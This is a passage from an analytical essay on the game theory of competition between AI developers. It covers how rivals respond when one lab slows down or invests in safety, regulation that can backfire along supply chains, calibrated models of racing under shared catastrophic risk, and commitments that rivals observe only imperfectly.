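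Climate policy raises the same problem. In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), the economist Michael Hoel asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions unilaterally, perhaps to set a good example. If each extra tonne does more damage when there is already more pollution, the cut makes other countries' extra emissions less harmful, so they emit more. When the countries act independently, the total still falls, but by less than the first country's cut. Hoel also found that if a country commits to a unilateral cut before negotiating an agreement with the others, total emissions can end up higher than if it had bargained selfishly, because the commitment changes what each side can expect if the talks fail. A developer that hopes its own pledge will lead to an industry-wide agreement may face a similar risk.

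### The contest for the prize

So far the firms have had nothing to win by being fast. Suppose now that a firm puts effort $x$ into speed, its rival puts in $y$, and the firm wins a prize worth $V$ with a probability equal to its share of the total:

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

The cross-effect is $V(x-y)/(x+y)^3$. It is positive for the firm racing harder and negative for the other, which is why the favourite and underdog reacted in opposite ways in the earlier contest. Avinash Dixit analysed this asymmetry in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987).

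In this example, the prize is worth 2 to the front-runner and 1 to the laggard. Each firm's best response is $\sqrt{Vy} - y$, where $V$ is the prize's value to that firm and $y$ is its rival's effort.

| | Front-runner's speed | Laggard's speed | Total speed | Front-runner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous game | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Front-runner slows to 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.248 | 0.548 | 0.795 | 0.205 |
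| Laggard slows to 0.15 | 0.398 | 0.150 | 0.548 | 1.055 | 0.124 |

When the front-runner slows, the laggard speeds up, offsetting about 18 percent of the reduction. When the laggard slows, the front-runner also slows, by about 65 percent as much. The laggard therefore has to slow only half as much as the front-runner to bring total speed down to the same level. Doing so slightly raises the laggard's payoff, whereas the front-runner loses about a tenth of its payoff when it is the one to slow.

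People who want AI development to slow down tend to appeal to the front-runner. In this model, the front-runner is the firm whose restraint its rival offsets, but the offset is small, so total speed still falls. Safety effort triggers this offset only to the extent that it slows the front-runner down. If the front-runner pays for more safety researchers out of spare cash, the laggard has no slowdown to exploit.

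Dixit took the order of moves as given and found that a favourite who can commit first chooses more effort than in the simultaneous game, while an underdog who can commit first chooses less. Baik and Shogren replied to Dixit with the finding that the underdog will choose to go first. Wolfgang Leininger reached a similar conclusion in *More Efficient Rent-Seeking* (1993), where contestants spend money to capture a prize and the spending itself produces nothing.

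With the prize values above, both firms again do best when the laggard moves first. The laggard commits to a speed of 0.125 and the front-runner slows to 0.375, so total speed is 0.5, compared with 0.667 in the simultaneous game and 1 when the front-runner leads.

The results so far are for two firms. If those two are equal, the cross-effect is zero and each ignores small changes by the other. With three equal firms, each is an underdog against the other two combined, so the others respond when one slows down. If the prize is worth 1 to each firm, all three race at a speed of 0.222. If A slows to 0.15, B and C each speed up to about 0.235, and together they offset about 36 percent of A's reduction. A firm that wants to slow down is therefore worse off against several close competitors than against a single equal rival.

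Firms in such a field may race faster if they can see each other's efforts. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) finds that when contestants are identical, information about earlier players' efforts raises total effort, which is highest under full transparency and lowest under none. For three firms and a prize of 1, total speed is 0.667 if they move simultaneously and 0.789 if each firm sees the ones before it. The first firm races at 0.359, well above its 0.222 in the simultaneous game, because its speed discourages those that follow. In the unequal pair above, however, total speed falls when the laggard leads, so whether visible commitments slow a race depends on how many firms are in it and how evenly matched they are.

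None of these contests includes a catastrophe. Calibrated models of the AI race include both the prize and the shared danger, and rivals' net response depends on the size of each.

### Customers and suppliers

Safety can also be part of what a firm sells. A travel agency that uses a chatbot loses money and reputation if the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example and models such firms with a version of Cournot's market in which the products are partial substitutes. A firm's profit before fixed payments is

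$$M q_i^2$$

where $M$ is the size of the market and $q_i$ the firm's sales to a representative customer. Sales fall when the firm's own unit cost rises, accidents included, and rise when its rivals' costs do.

In this market, a safer rival hurts a firm because it has lower costs, sells more and takes some of the firm's customers. The cross-effect is also negative, because a firm's gain from making each sale safer is proportional to its number of sales. For example, if firms A and B both have unit costs of 0.4 and their products are halfway to being identical, then when B eliminates accidents that cost it 0.1 per unit, its sales rise by 22 percent and A's fall by about 6 percent. The value to A of cutting its own accident costs falls by the same percentage as its sales.

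So A offsets only a little. Tsoy assumes that AI changes the firms' costs only slightly, and under the resulting approximation a firm's safety investment does not depend on its rivals' investments. Competition still leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because each ignores the sales it takes from the others.

The negative spillover reverses the leader's incentive. When rivals offset the leader's effort and the leader gains from a rival doing less, the sign rule implies that a profit-seeking leader invests more than in the simultaneous game. A developer that sells on safety would invest early and heavily to win customers, even if it did not care about the public. This depends on buyers being able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. If buyers only compare a firm with its competitor, safety becomes a contest of the kind Dixit studied.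 The firm with the better safety record then responds to a challenge by improving its record further, and the firm behind may give up when the gap widens.

A supplier and its business customer can be leader and follower too. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer that moves first and a specialist that adapts its model for, say, hospitals or law firms. The two share the revenue from the final product. In a version with safety as the only attribute, Laufer and colleagues let the developer bring the product to a safety level $\beta_0$ and the specialist raise it to $\beta_1$. The payoffs are

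$$\delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where $r$ is revenue per unit of safety, $\delta$ is the developer's share of it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the costs of the work. Without regulation, the specialist adds $(1-\delta)r/2c_1$ whatever the developer has done, so it ignores the leader. If the firms split the revenue equally and the other parameters are 1, the developer provides 0.25, the specialist adds 0.25, and final safety is 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

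Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The specialist must now make up any shortfall, so once the developer's contribution is low enough, each further unit the developer withdraws forces the specialist to add one. The developer cuts its safety work to zero and the specialist does all 0.49. Final safety falls by 0.01, the developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business.

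With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, and a floor near the bottom of that range reduces the product's safety by a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A floor of 0.5 or higher prevents a decline. Floors that backfire reduce safety because they lead a follower that would have ignored the leader's effort to offset it fully.

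The effect extends beyond this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that when performance is a second attribute and costs are quadratic, every game has some weak floor on the specialist that backfires, provided that improving one attribute does not raise the cost of improving the other too much. Letting the firms bargain over revenue shares did not remove the problem in their simulations. A floor on the developer alone does not backfire.

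Minimum safety requirements for both firms can make both better off. In the safety-only game, Laufer and colleagues consider a rule that requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product to reach 1. The rule doubles final safety to 1 and raises each firm's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms can't commit to this outcome without regulation, because the specialist would go back on any promise to do its part once the developer had invested.

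Tsoy finds no backfiring in a similar chain. One provider serves several competing specialists, and accidents become rarer as the model receives more safety training. If the provider collects $n$ units of safety data and specialist $i$ collects $k_i$, the specialist's product has the benefit of $k_i + n^\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because general data transfers imperfectly to a particular use. Each specialist aims at a target $k_m$ and collects only what is missing:

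$$k_i = \max(0,\; k_m - n^\rho)$$

If the target is 100 and the provider's data is worth 50 to the specialist, the specialist collects 50, and if the data is worth 80, the specialist collects 20. Total safety stays at 100 until the provider's data alone is worth more than that. The specialist then collects nothing and the total rises. Even below the target, the provider's work saves every specialist the same effort, and the provider recovers some of the saving through higher fees. Because bargaining gives it only part of that gain, the provider may invest less than would maximize the industry's profits.

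A floor below the target changes nothing in this model, and Tsoy shows that a floor above it does not reduce anyone's investment. He says he disagrees with Laufer and colleagues because they assume quadratic costs and leave out competition and the bargaining process. It seems to me that the disagreement depends mainly on how the specialist responds before regulation.

In Laufer's model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a floor creates offsetting that wasn't there before. In Tsoy's model, the specialist already tops up to a target, so a floor below that target gives the provider nothing new to exploit. Tsoy's model covers everyday accidents but not catastrophic risks, so it doesn't support conclusions about the danger the firms share in the survival model.

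### Telling the channels apart in a real industry

Shared survival matters most if the people who run AI companies believe a competitor could well cause a disaster that reaches them. Their private estimates of that risk would be more informative than their public statements. An estimate of 30 percent would give them a strong reason to match the leader's effort, while 1 percent would give them almost none.

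When safety knowledge is pooled, the leader's and follower's efforts are substitutes if the follower's safety team drops a problem after the leader publishes on it and moves its staff to product work. If the team instead adopts the leader's method and runs more tests of its own because testing has become cheaper, the publication has led the follower to match the leader's effort.

The contest channel depends on how many firms are close to the front and how far apart they are. Release dates and compute budgets would show whether trailing firms speed up when the leader delays a model. For the market channel, it would help to know whether customers switch suppliers after an accident, whether contracts specify a level of safety, and whether specialists cut their own testing when the underlying model improves.

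Simple correlations between firms' safety budgets would be misleading, because two developers may both spend more in the same quarter in response to a new danger or law, even if neither reacted to the other. A better test needs a change in the leader's effort that is unrelated to its rivals' circumstances, such as a cut caused by a funding shortfall or the departure of a research team. It also needs separate figures for different kinds of safety work, because the same follower might match a leader's precautions against losing control of a model, offset its published research, and ignore its spending on customer-facing safeguards. A single figure for "safety spending" would hide these differences.

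## What do models of the AI race say one lab's restraint achieves?

Recent models of the AI race combine the prize for being first and the labs' shared danger in a single payoff, which makes it possible to work out what rivals do, on balance, when one lab holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too. Gan (2026) is less hopeful, and calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if one of three labs almost stops its research, it achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would.

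### Models in which every lab chooses at once

Work on AI races usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe it in *Racing to Ruin* as a static race between AI developers who choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The developers choose simultaneously, so nobody leads and one developer's caution cannot change anyone else's.

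*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also has developers choose simultaneously, but gives one of them cheaper compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer loses $d$ if somebody does.

Jensen and colleagues solved this game numerically. A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, because more performance can make safety harder to achieve. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible, because the other developers can barely compete and the favoured one can focus on safety with little fear of losing. This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake would have less reason to shift its focus to safety.

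Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer usually makes a disaster less likely if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, meaning that it believes safety is harder to achieve. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. Any extra safety comes from a wide lead over competitors. A lab that commits to caution in a close race lacks that lead, so what it achieves depends on how its rivals respond.

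### A careful rival makes losing less dangerous

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that slows down spends what it saves on safety, so restraint and safety effort are the same choice. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

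In the paper's abstract, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the more guarded claim that commitment devices, among other policies, can improve welfare "in some environments". Neither the abstract nor the school's summary specifies which environments, so it is unclear how many rivals there can be, or how large the prize, before the result no longer holds.

In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that staying out gives a firm no protection, so it may as well try to win.

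The same reasoning suggests why a firm would relax when its rival becomes careful. In one version of Jensen and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Suppose the prize is worth 1, every firm loses 2 in a disaster, and either firm's system would be safe with a probability of 60 percent. Leaving aside the cost of compute, the winner expects $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. The loser faces the same risk of disaster with no chance at the prize, so it expects −0.8. Both firms race because winning, despite its negative expected payoff, is 0.6 better than losing.

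Now suppose firm A commits to caution, which gives its system an 80 percent chance of being safe. If B loses, its expected payoff is only −0.4, so winning is better than losing by 0.2 instead of 0.6, and B has much less reason to hurry. B's own safety work also becomes more valuable, because A has slowed down and B is now more likely to build the system whose risks everyone shares. Both effects lead B to match A's caution.

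The leader need not be a private firm. The researchers also find that a government-backed project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Such a project could accept a loss that a company's investors would not.

### Releasing a product now or testing it first

A lab can also show restraint by delaying the release of a finished system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that decide whether to deploy in the first of two periods or to test first and deploy in the second. Each technology is unsafe with probability $\lambda$, and the two risks are positively correlated because AI companies build on similar methods. Early deployment reveals whether a product is safe, whereas testing may miss a fault. A firm that deploys a safe product early keeps more than half the market when its rival deploys later.

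Choi and colleagues assume that early deployment loses money on average in the first period, so a firm deploys early only for later gains. They find that competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy too early. In some cases this is the only equilibrium. In others, both firms would also be willing to wait if each expected the other to, and Choi and colleagues attribute the race in these cases to the "fear of missing out".

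A leader's commitment has very different effects in these two situations. Suppose that testing is perfect, each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and both are safe with a probability of 72 percent. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 5. If the early firm later keeps 70 percent of the market, the payoffs, with A's first, are:

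| | B deploys early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys early | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.38, 0.30 |
| A waits | 0.30, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.44 |

Each firm wants to do what the other does. A firm loses less by deploying early if its rival is already in the market, because it then serves half the customers and bears half the expected loss. So if one firm commits to waiting, the other waits too, and the race disappears, just as the aggressive equilibrium disappeared in Myerson's game.

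If the early firm keeps 80 percent of the market instead, B gets 0.46 by deploying early while A waits and 0.44 by waiting too, so B deploys early whatever A does. A's commitment then lowers its own payoff from 0.34 to 0.22 without changing B's timing. This modest change in the first-mover advantage is enough to move B from fully matching A's restraint to not matching it at all.

A rival's actions can also offset a leader's restraint. Choi and colleagues find that when tests are imprecise and the two technologies are nearly identical, a firm may prefer to let its rival deploy first and learn from the outcome. A leader that commits to waiting could then leave its rival to take the risk of deploying first.

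### Gan's race over arrival dates

Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab chooses a research share $x$, the fraction of its compute that goes to capability research, and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers.

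Restraint here means that a lab spends a smaller share of its compute on research and uses the compute it saves to serve customers, not to improve safety. Slowing down lowers the risk only because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. The drawback is that the lab spends longer running systems that are already dangerous.

With Gan's baseline values filled in, a lab with research share $x$ finishes after

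$$T(x) = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\right)$$

months. This is 18 months at a share of 50 percent and 22.1 months at 25 percent. Halving research costs only four months because the slower lab reaches the later stages with more compute.

Let $H(x)$ be the cumulative hazard of a takeoff at share $x$, meaning the monthly hazard of catastrophe summed over the period. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At a share of 50 percent, $H$ is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. Each of $N$ labs contributes one $N$th of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them leaves every lab with nothing.

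The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Lab $n$ wins it with probability

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_n)}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T(x_m)}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival counts. Gan sets it at 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

The lab's payoff is

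$$U_n = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\; e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The second discounts the payoff for the time until the lab finishes, at a rate $r$ of 0.25 percent a month. $B$ is the stake a surviving lab keeps even if it loses the contest, and $\Pi$ is the prize, which Gan sets at three times $B$.

Suppose a lab considers arriving one month later. Let $V$ be the cumulative hazard that the delay would save if every lab accepted it. One lab acting alone saves only $V/N$. Against this it loses $r$ by waiting and some of its chance of the prize. When the labs are level, the second loss is $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Setting the saving equal to the two losses and multiplying by $N$ gives the racing condition:

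$$V(x_R) = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

With three labs, a racing lab refuses a month's delay unless it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3 percent, and the contest accounts for 7.5 of that 8.3. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets a single research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff. Some lab wins the prize in any case, so the group gains nothing from speed and accepts a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. The labs then put 0.06 percent of their compute into research and take 69 months, and the risk is 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

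### When rivals slow down as well

If one lab commits to a lower research share before the others choose, every lab becomes more likely to survive. This added safety raises a rival's payoff by the same proportion whatever speed the rival chooses, so it gives the rival no reason to change speed. The rival reacts only because its chance of winning the prize has also risen.

One month of extra speed raises a lab's payoff by the proportion $\kappa q(p)$, where $p$ is its chance of winning and

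$$q(p) = \frac{\Pi p(1-p)}{B + \Pi p}$$

The numerator measures the extra prize money. It is largest when $p$ is one half, since a month makes little difference to a lab that is almost sure to win or to lose. The denominator is what the lab expects to have if it survives. A catastrophe would destroy all of it, so a lab that expects more needs a bigger gain before it will accept the same danger. When a rival slows, $p$ rises. While $p$ is below one half, this increases both the numerator and the denominator, so the lab's response depends on which grows faster.

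Gan obtains the answer from the cross-effect of a rival's research, here taken on the logarithm of a lab's payoff:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left(\frac{\partial \ln U_i}{\partial x_i}\right) = -\,q'(p_i)\,(\kappa\tau_i p_i)(\kappa\tau_j p_j)$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of months that a little more research saves. Both brackets on the right are positive, so the labs' speeds are strategic complements when $q$ falls as $p$ rises. This happens when $\Pi p^2$ exceeds $B(1-2p)$. With $N$ level labs, $p$ is $1/N$, and the condition becomes

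$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

When one of two labs slows slightly, its rival slows too for any positive prize. With three labs, the rivals slow if the prize is more than 3 times the stake, and with four labs, if it is more than 8 times the stake. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up.

A larger prize makes every lab race harder initially, but it also makes rivals more willing to follow a lab that slows. Suppose the stake is negligible beside the prize. A lab with a one-third chance of winning could at best triple its expected payoff by making its win certain, while a lab with a one-half chance could only double it. Rivals whose odds improve when another lab slows therefore have less to gain by racing. If instead the prize is small beside the stake, a lab's expected payoff hardly changes with its odds, and only the extra prize money matters. Three evenly matched labs then react as they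 did in the contest without a catastrophe, where two firms sped up when the third slowed down.

Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize of three stakes, lies exactly on the threshold. At that prize, a month of speed is worth 2.4 percent of the payoff to a lab with a one-quarter chance of winning, 2.5 percent at one third and 2.25 percent at one half. Each lab starts with a one-third chance, where speed is worth the most, so the others do not respond to a small change by one lab. If one lab slows down a lot, its two rivals each have nearly a one-half chance of winning. Speed is then worth less to them, so they slow down too.

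The sign rule for leaders implies that a lab that cares only about its own payoff would show some restraint in a race between two labs, because their speeds are complements. With three labs, at Gan's baseline, it has no reason to depart from the speed it would choose if all labs moved simultaneously. With four, it would want to go faster, because rivals respond to a slower leader by speeding up. In Gan's calibration, however, four labs already put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, so none can go faster.

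The formula for $q$ also applies when one lab is ahead. If the prize is worth three times the stake, a lab with more than a one-third chance of winning slows down when a rival does, and a lab with less than a one-third chance speeds up. The front-runner is therefore the lab that slows down in response to a trailing rival's restraint. The contest models without a catastrophe have the same asymmetry.

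In this model, a lab can increase its safety effort without restraining its research by moving compute from customers to safety. This makes everyone more likely to survive but doesn't change the contest, so under the payoff above, its rivals neither match the effort nor offset it.

### One restrained lab out of three

Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing labs commits to a lower share and the other two reach a new equilibrium between themselves.

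| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three adopt the same share | Part of the common rule's reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all race) | 50% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals match the restraint only weakly. When one lab cuts its share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been 61 percent under Gan's formulas. So about 14 of the 18 points come from the restrained lab's own slowdown and about 4 from the rivals' response. In the milder cases, the rivals' response accounts for one or two points.

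Restraint by one of three labs removes about a third of the cumulative hazard but has less than a third of the common rule's effect on the risk, mainly because chances of survival multiply. With the other labs' speeds held fixed, each lab that moves from 50 percent to 0.06 percent multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.56. The first lab to move therefore adds the least, raising the chance from 25 to 39 percent, while the second raises it from 39 to 61 percent and the third from 61 to 94 percent.

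### What restraint costs the lab, and who gains

Gan does not report the labs' payoffs in these cases, but they follow from the formulas. Take the lab that cuts its research to 10 percent. It finishes after 28.2 months and its rivals, at 46 percent, after 18.5. A lag of 9.7 months multiplies its odds against each rival by $e^{-0.075 \times 9.7}$, or 0.48, so its chance of the prize is $0.48/2.48$, about 19 percent. The labs survive with a probability of 32 percent, and discounting takes off 7 percent. In units of the stake $B$, the restrained lab's payoff is

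$$0.32 \times 0.93 \times (3 \times 0.19 + 1) \approx 0.47$$

The same steps give the other payoffs below. They use Gan's rounded shares and risks, so the second decimal place is approximate.

| Restrained lab's research share | Its chance of the prize | Its payoff | Each rival's payoff | Each lab's payoff if all three adopt the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all race) | 33% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
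| 10% | 19% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| 0.06% | 1% | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.58 |

A lab that restrains itself moderately, cutting its research to 10 percent, lowers the risk of catastrophe by 7 percentage points and loses around 1 percent of its payoff, though the loss is small enough that rounding makes its exact size uncertain. The lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 19 percent, but its chance of surviving rises from 25 to 32 percent, and the two changes nearly cancel out. A lab that cared even slightly about the world beyond its own payoff would accept this loss in exchange for the lower risk.

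Near-total restraint reduces the lab's payoff by about a fifth and removes almost all of its chance of winning the prize. Most of the benefit goes to its rivals, which are safer and face one fewer competitor. Each rival gains about 0.54, more than five times what the restrained lab loses. As in the worked example with matching, every lab would like another to go first.

The restrained lab's payoff also depends on the generous assumption that it keeps its full stake even when, at 0.06 percent, it finishes four years after its rivals. That stake accounts for 0.36 of its 0.38 payoff. A real company four years behind the best AI in the world might have lost its customers and investors long before then. If it kept only half its stake, its payoff would be about 0.19, and near-total restraint would leave it with 60 percent less than it could expect from racing.

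If all three labs adopted the common share, each would be far better off, at 1.58 instead of 0.48. Gan points out that a voluntary pledge to do so would not hold. At the common share, one more month of delay reduces the hazard by far less than the 8.3 percent a racing lab requires, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

### Why the models disagree

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whose system can cause a catastrophe. In the version of Jensen and colleagues' model where only the winner's system is dangerous, a firm races partly to keep a careless rival from winning, so it has less reason to race when the rival becomes careful. In Gan's model, every lab's research is dangerous, whichever lab wins. Winning does not protect a lab from its rivals' systems, so their caution gives it no reason to stop racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared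 Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe similarly enters every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so even a much worse catastrophe would not slow the race.

Which assumption is better depends on how one expects AI to go wrong. If the danger comes from the first system to surpass human experts, and that system then shapes everything after it, a lab has good reason to relax when its rival is careful. If any lab could lose control of a system during development, the labs' situation is closer to Gan's case.

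The models also differ in what a lab gives up to be careful. In the shared-survival calculation, a firm spends money on safety whether or not a catastrophe follows, so a rival's caution makes that spending more worthwhile. In Gan's model, restraint delays a lab's payoff and lowers its chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe would make both the payoff and the prize worthless. When a rival becomes safer, the lab's gains and losses from slowing down therefore grow in the same proportion, and its choice stays the same. A rival might match another lab's spending on safety staff but ignore its delays.

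Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin* that a rival's progress never lowers a firm's proportional gain from advancing, so a slower rival can never make a firm more eager to advance in their model. Gan's threshold identifies a case that this assumption excludes, in which several equally advanced labs compete for a prize that is not much larger than what the losers keep.

### How far Gan's numbers depend on the assumed risk

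The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. Gan also reports a case in which a common rule would lower the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent. If only one lab adopted the rule's research share and its rivals did not react, the risk would fall to about 18 or 19 percent. That drop is roughly 30 percent of the reduction under the common rule, about the same proportion as in the baseline.

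The strength of the contest, $\kappa$, changes much more. Gan sets $\kappa$, rather than measuring it, so that racing labs choose a research share of 50 percent. If the risk is 75 percent, labs would race that hard only in a fierce contest. If it is 25 percent, a weak contest is enough, and the fitted $\kappa$ implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by only 1.12. How much of the prize a lab loses through restraint therefore depends mostly on two assumptions, about the danger and about the labs' speed.

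The method fails below a risk of about 12 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would push the labs past a 50 percent share. In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

The model also fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, and Gan tests this assumption by imposing higher shares on all three labs. At 25 percent, the labs raise their research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. More safety makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster, which offsets some of the improvement. A lab that announces a larger safety budget without limiting its speed might do the same, and its commitment would then reduce risk less than the same budget would at a constant speed.

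The payoff leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff, although a restrained lab has more compute left to sell. This makes restraint look more expensive than it would be for a company that sells access to its models.

Finally, each lab in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so a rival cannot wait to see whether the restrained lab falls behind, and the restrained lab cannot resume racing if nobody follows it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, instead lets two firms choose their speed at every date.

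## What happens when rivals cannot see the commitment clearly?

If the follower cannot see the leader's effort, it cannot respond to it, so the leader's extra effort lowers its own payoff without changing the follower's choice. In the worked example with $c = 0.5$, a leader that committed to 4 got the follower to choose 3. Suppose the follower sees nothing and expects the leader to choose 2, as in the simultaneous game. The follower then stays at 2. The leader, still at 4, earns 2 instead of the 4 it would have earned by choosing 2, and the follower earns 8. A profit-seeking leader would foresee this and go back to 2.

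An AI developer's rivals usually have some evidence of its safety effort, but some of that evidence is wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's entire advantage.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

To see why, let the leader choose only between 2 and 4, and the follower only between 2 and 3. The payoffs come from the worked example, with the leader's first:

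| | Follower chooses 2 | Follower chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 3.5 |
| Leader chooses 4 | 2, 8 | 5, 8.5 |

The follower gains 0.5 by choosing 3 instead of 2 if the leader is at 4, and loses 0.5 if the leader is at 2. It therefore chooses 3 whenever it thinks the leader is more likely to be at 4 than at 2. If it sees the leader's choice perfectly, it chooses 3 when the leader chooses 4 and 2 when the leader chooses 2, so the leader chooses 4 and earns 5.

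Now suppose the follower gets a report, "high" or "low", that is wrong 5 percent of the time. Both firms expect the leader to choose 4, but the report is low. Because the follower is already certain that the leader chose 4, it treats the report as an error and still chooses 3. But if the follower will choose 3 after either report, the leader would rather choose 2 and earn 6. So the leader would not choose 4 if both firms expected it to.

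The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is that of the simultaneous game, where both firms choose 2. In that equilibrium the follower also dismisses a high report as an error, so a leader that chose 4 would earn 2.

The argument holds even if the report is wrong only one time in a million. With perfect observation, a low report cannot be a mistake, so the follower has to believe it. If mistakes are possible, a follower that is certain of the leader's plan can dismiss any conflicting report as a mistake. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, attribute this result to the report having no value to the follower, which has nothing left to learn from it.

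### Equilibria in which the leader randomises

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. With 5 percent noise, the two-level game has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses 4 with probability 0.95. The follower always chooses 3 after a high report, and chooses it with probability 0.43 after a low one.

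In this equilibrium, a low report has two equally likely explanations. Either the leader chose 4 and the report is wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.05, or the leader chose 2 and the report is right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95. The follower is then indifferent between 2 and 3, and it mixes them in the proportion that makes the leader indifferent between 2 and 4. The leader earns about 4.91, nearly all of the 5 it would get under perfect observation.

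| Share of reports that are wrong | Leader chooses 4 with probability | Follower chooses 3 after a low report with probability | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.98 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.43 | 4.91 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 4.80 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.64 |

In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely commits. At 5 percent noise, it chooses 4 with probability 0.05, and the follower answers a high report with 3 about 73 percent of the time. The leader earns 4.07, hardly more than in the simultaneous game.

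Above 20 percent noise, both of these equilibria disappear, leaving only the simultaneous outcome. Even a follower that believed every report would then not reward the leader's effort reliably enough to make it worthwhile. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, solved Bagwell's original example by computer and found that the equilibrium with a high chance of commitment needs a signal that is right at least 75 percent of the time.

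Theory alone does not settle which of the three equilibria to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a selection theory that picks the one close to the outcome under perfect observation. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked which outcome leaders and followers would reach if they learned from experience or imitated whoever was doing well. Nearly all the learning processes they analysed can lead to the simultaneous outcome, and in typical cases it is the only one that lasts. The exception is a process in which members of a very large population keep switching to the best response to current play, and Oechssler and Schlag call the information this requires somewhat unrealistic.

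In one of their results, occasional experiments eventually lead a population to the simultaneous outcome if it is larger than one divided by the error rate, which is 20 at 5 percent noise. The method is inconclusive for smaller populations. There are far fewer than twenty frontier AI developers, and they won't get many rounds to learn from. In laboratory versions of the game, followers tend to treat a slightly noisy signal as accurate, which favours commitment.

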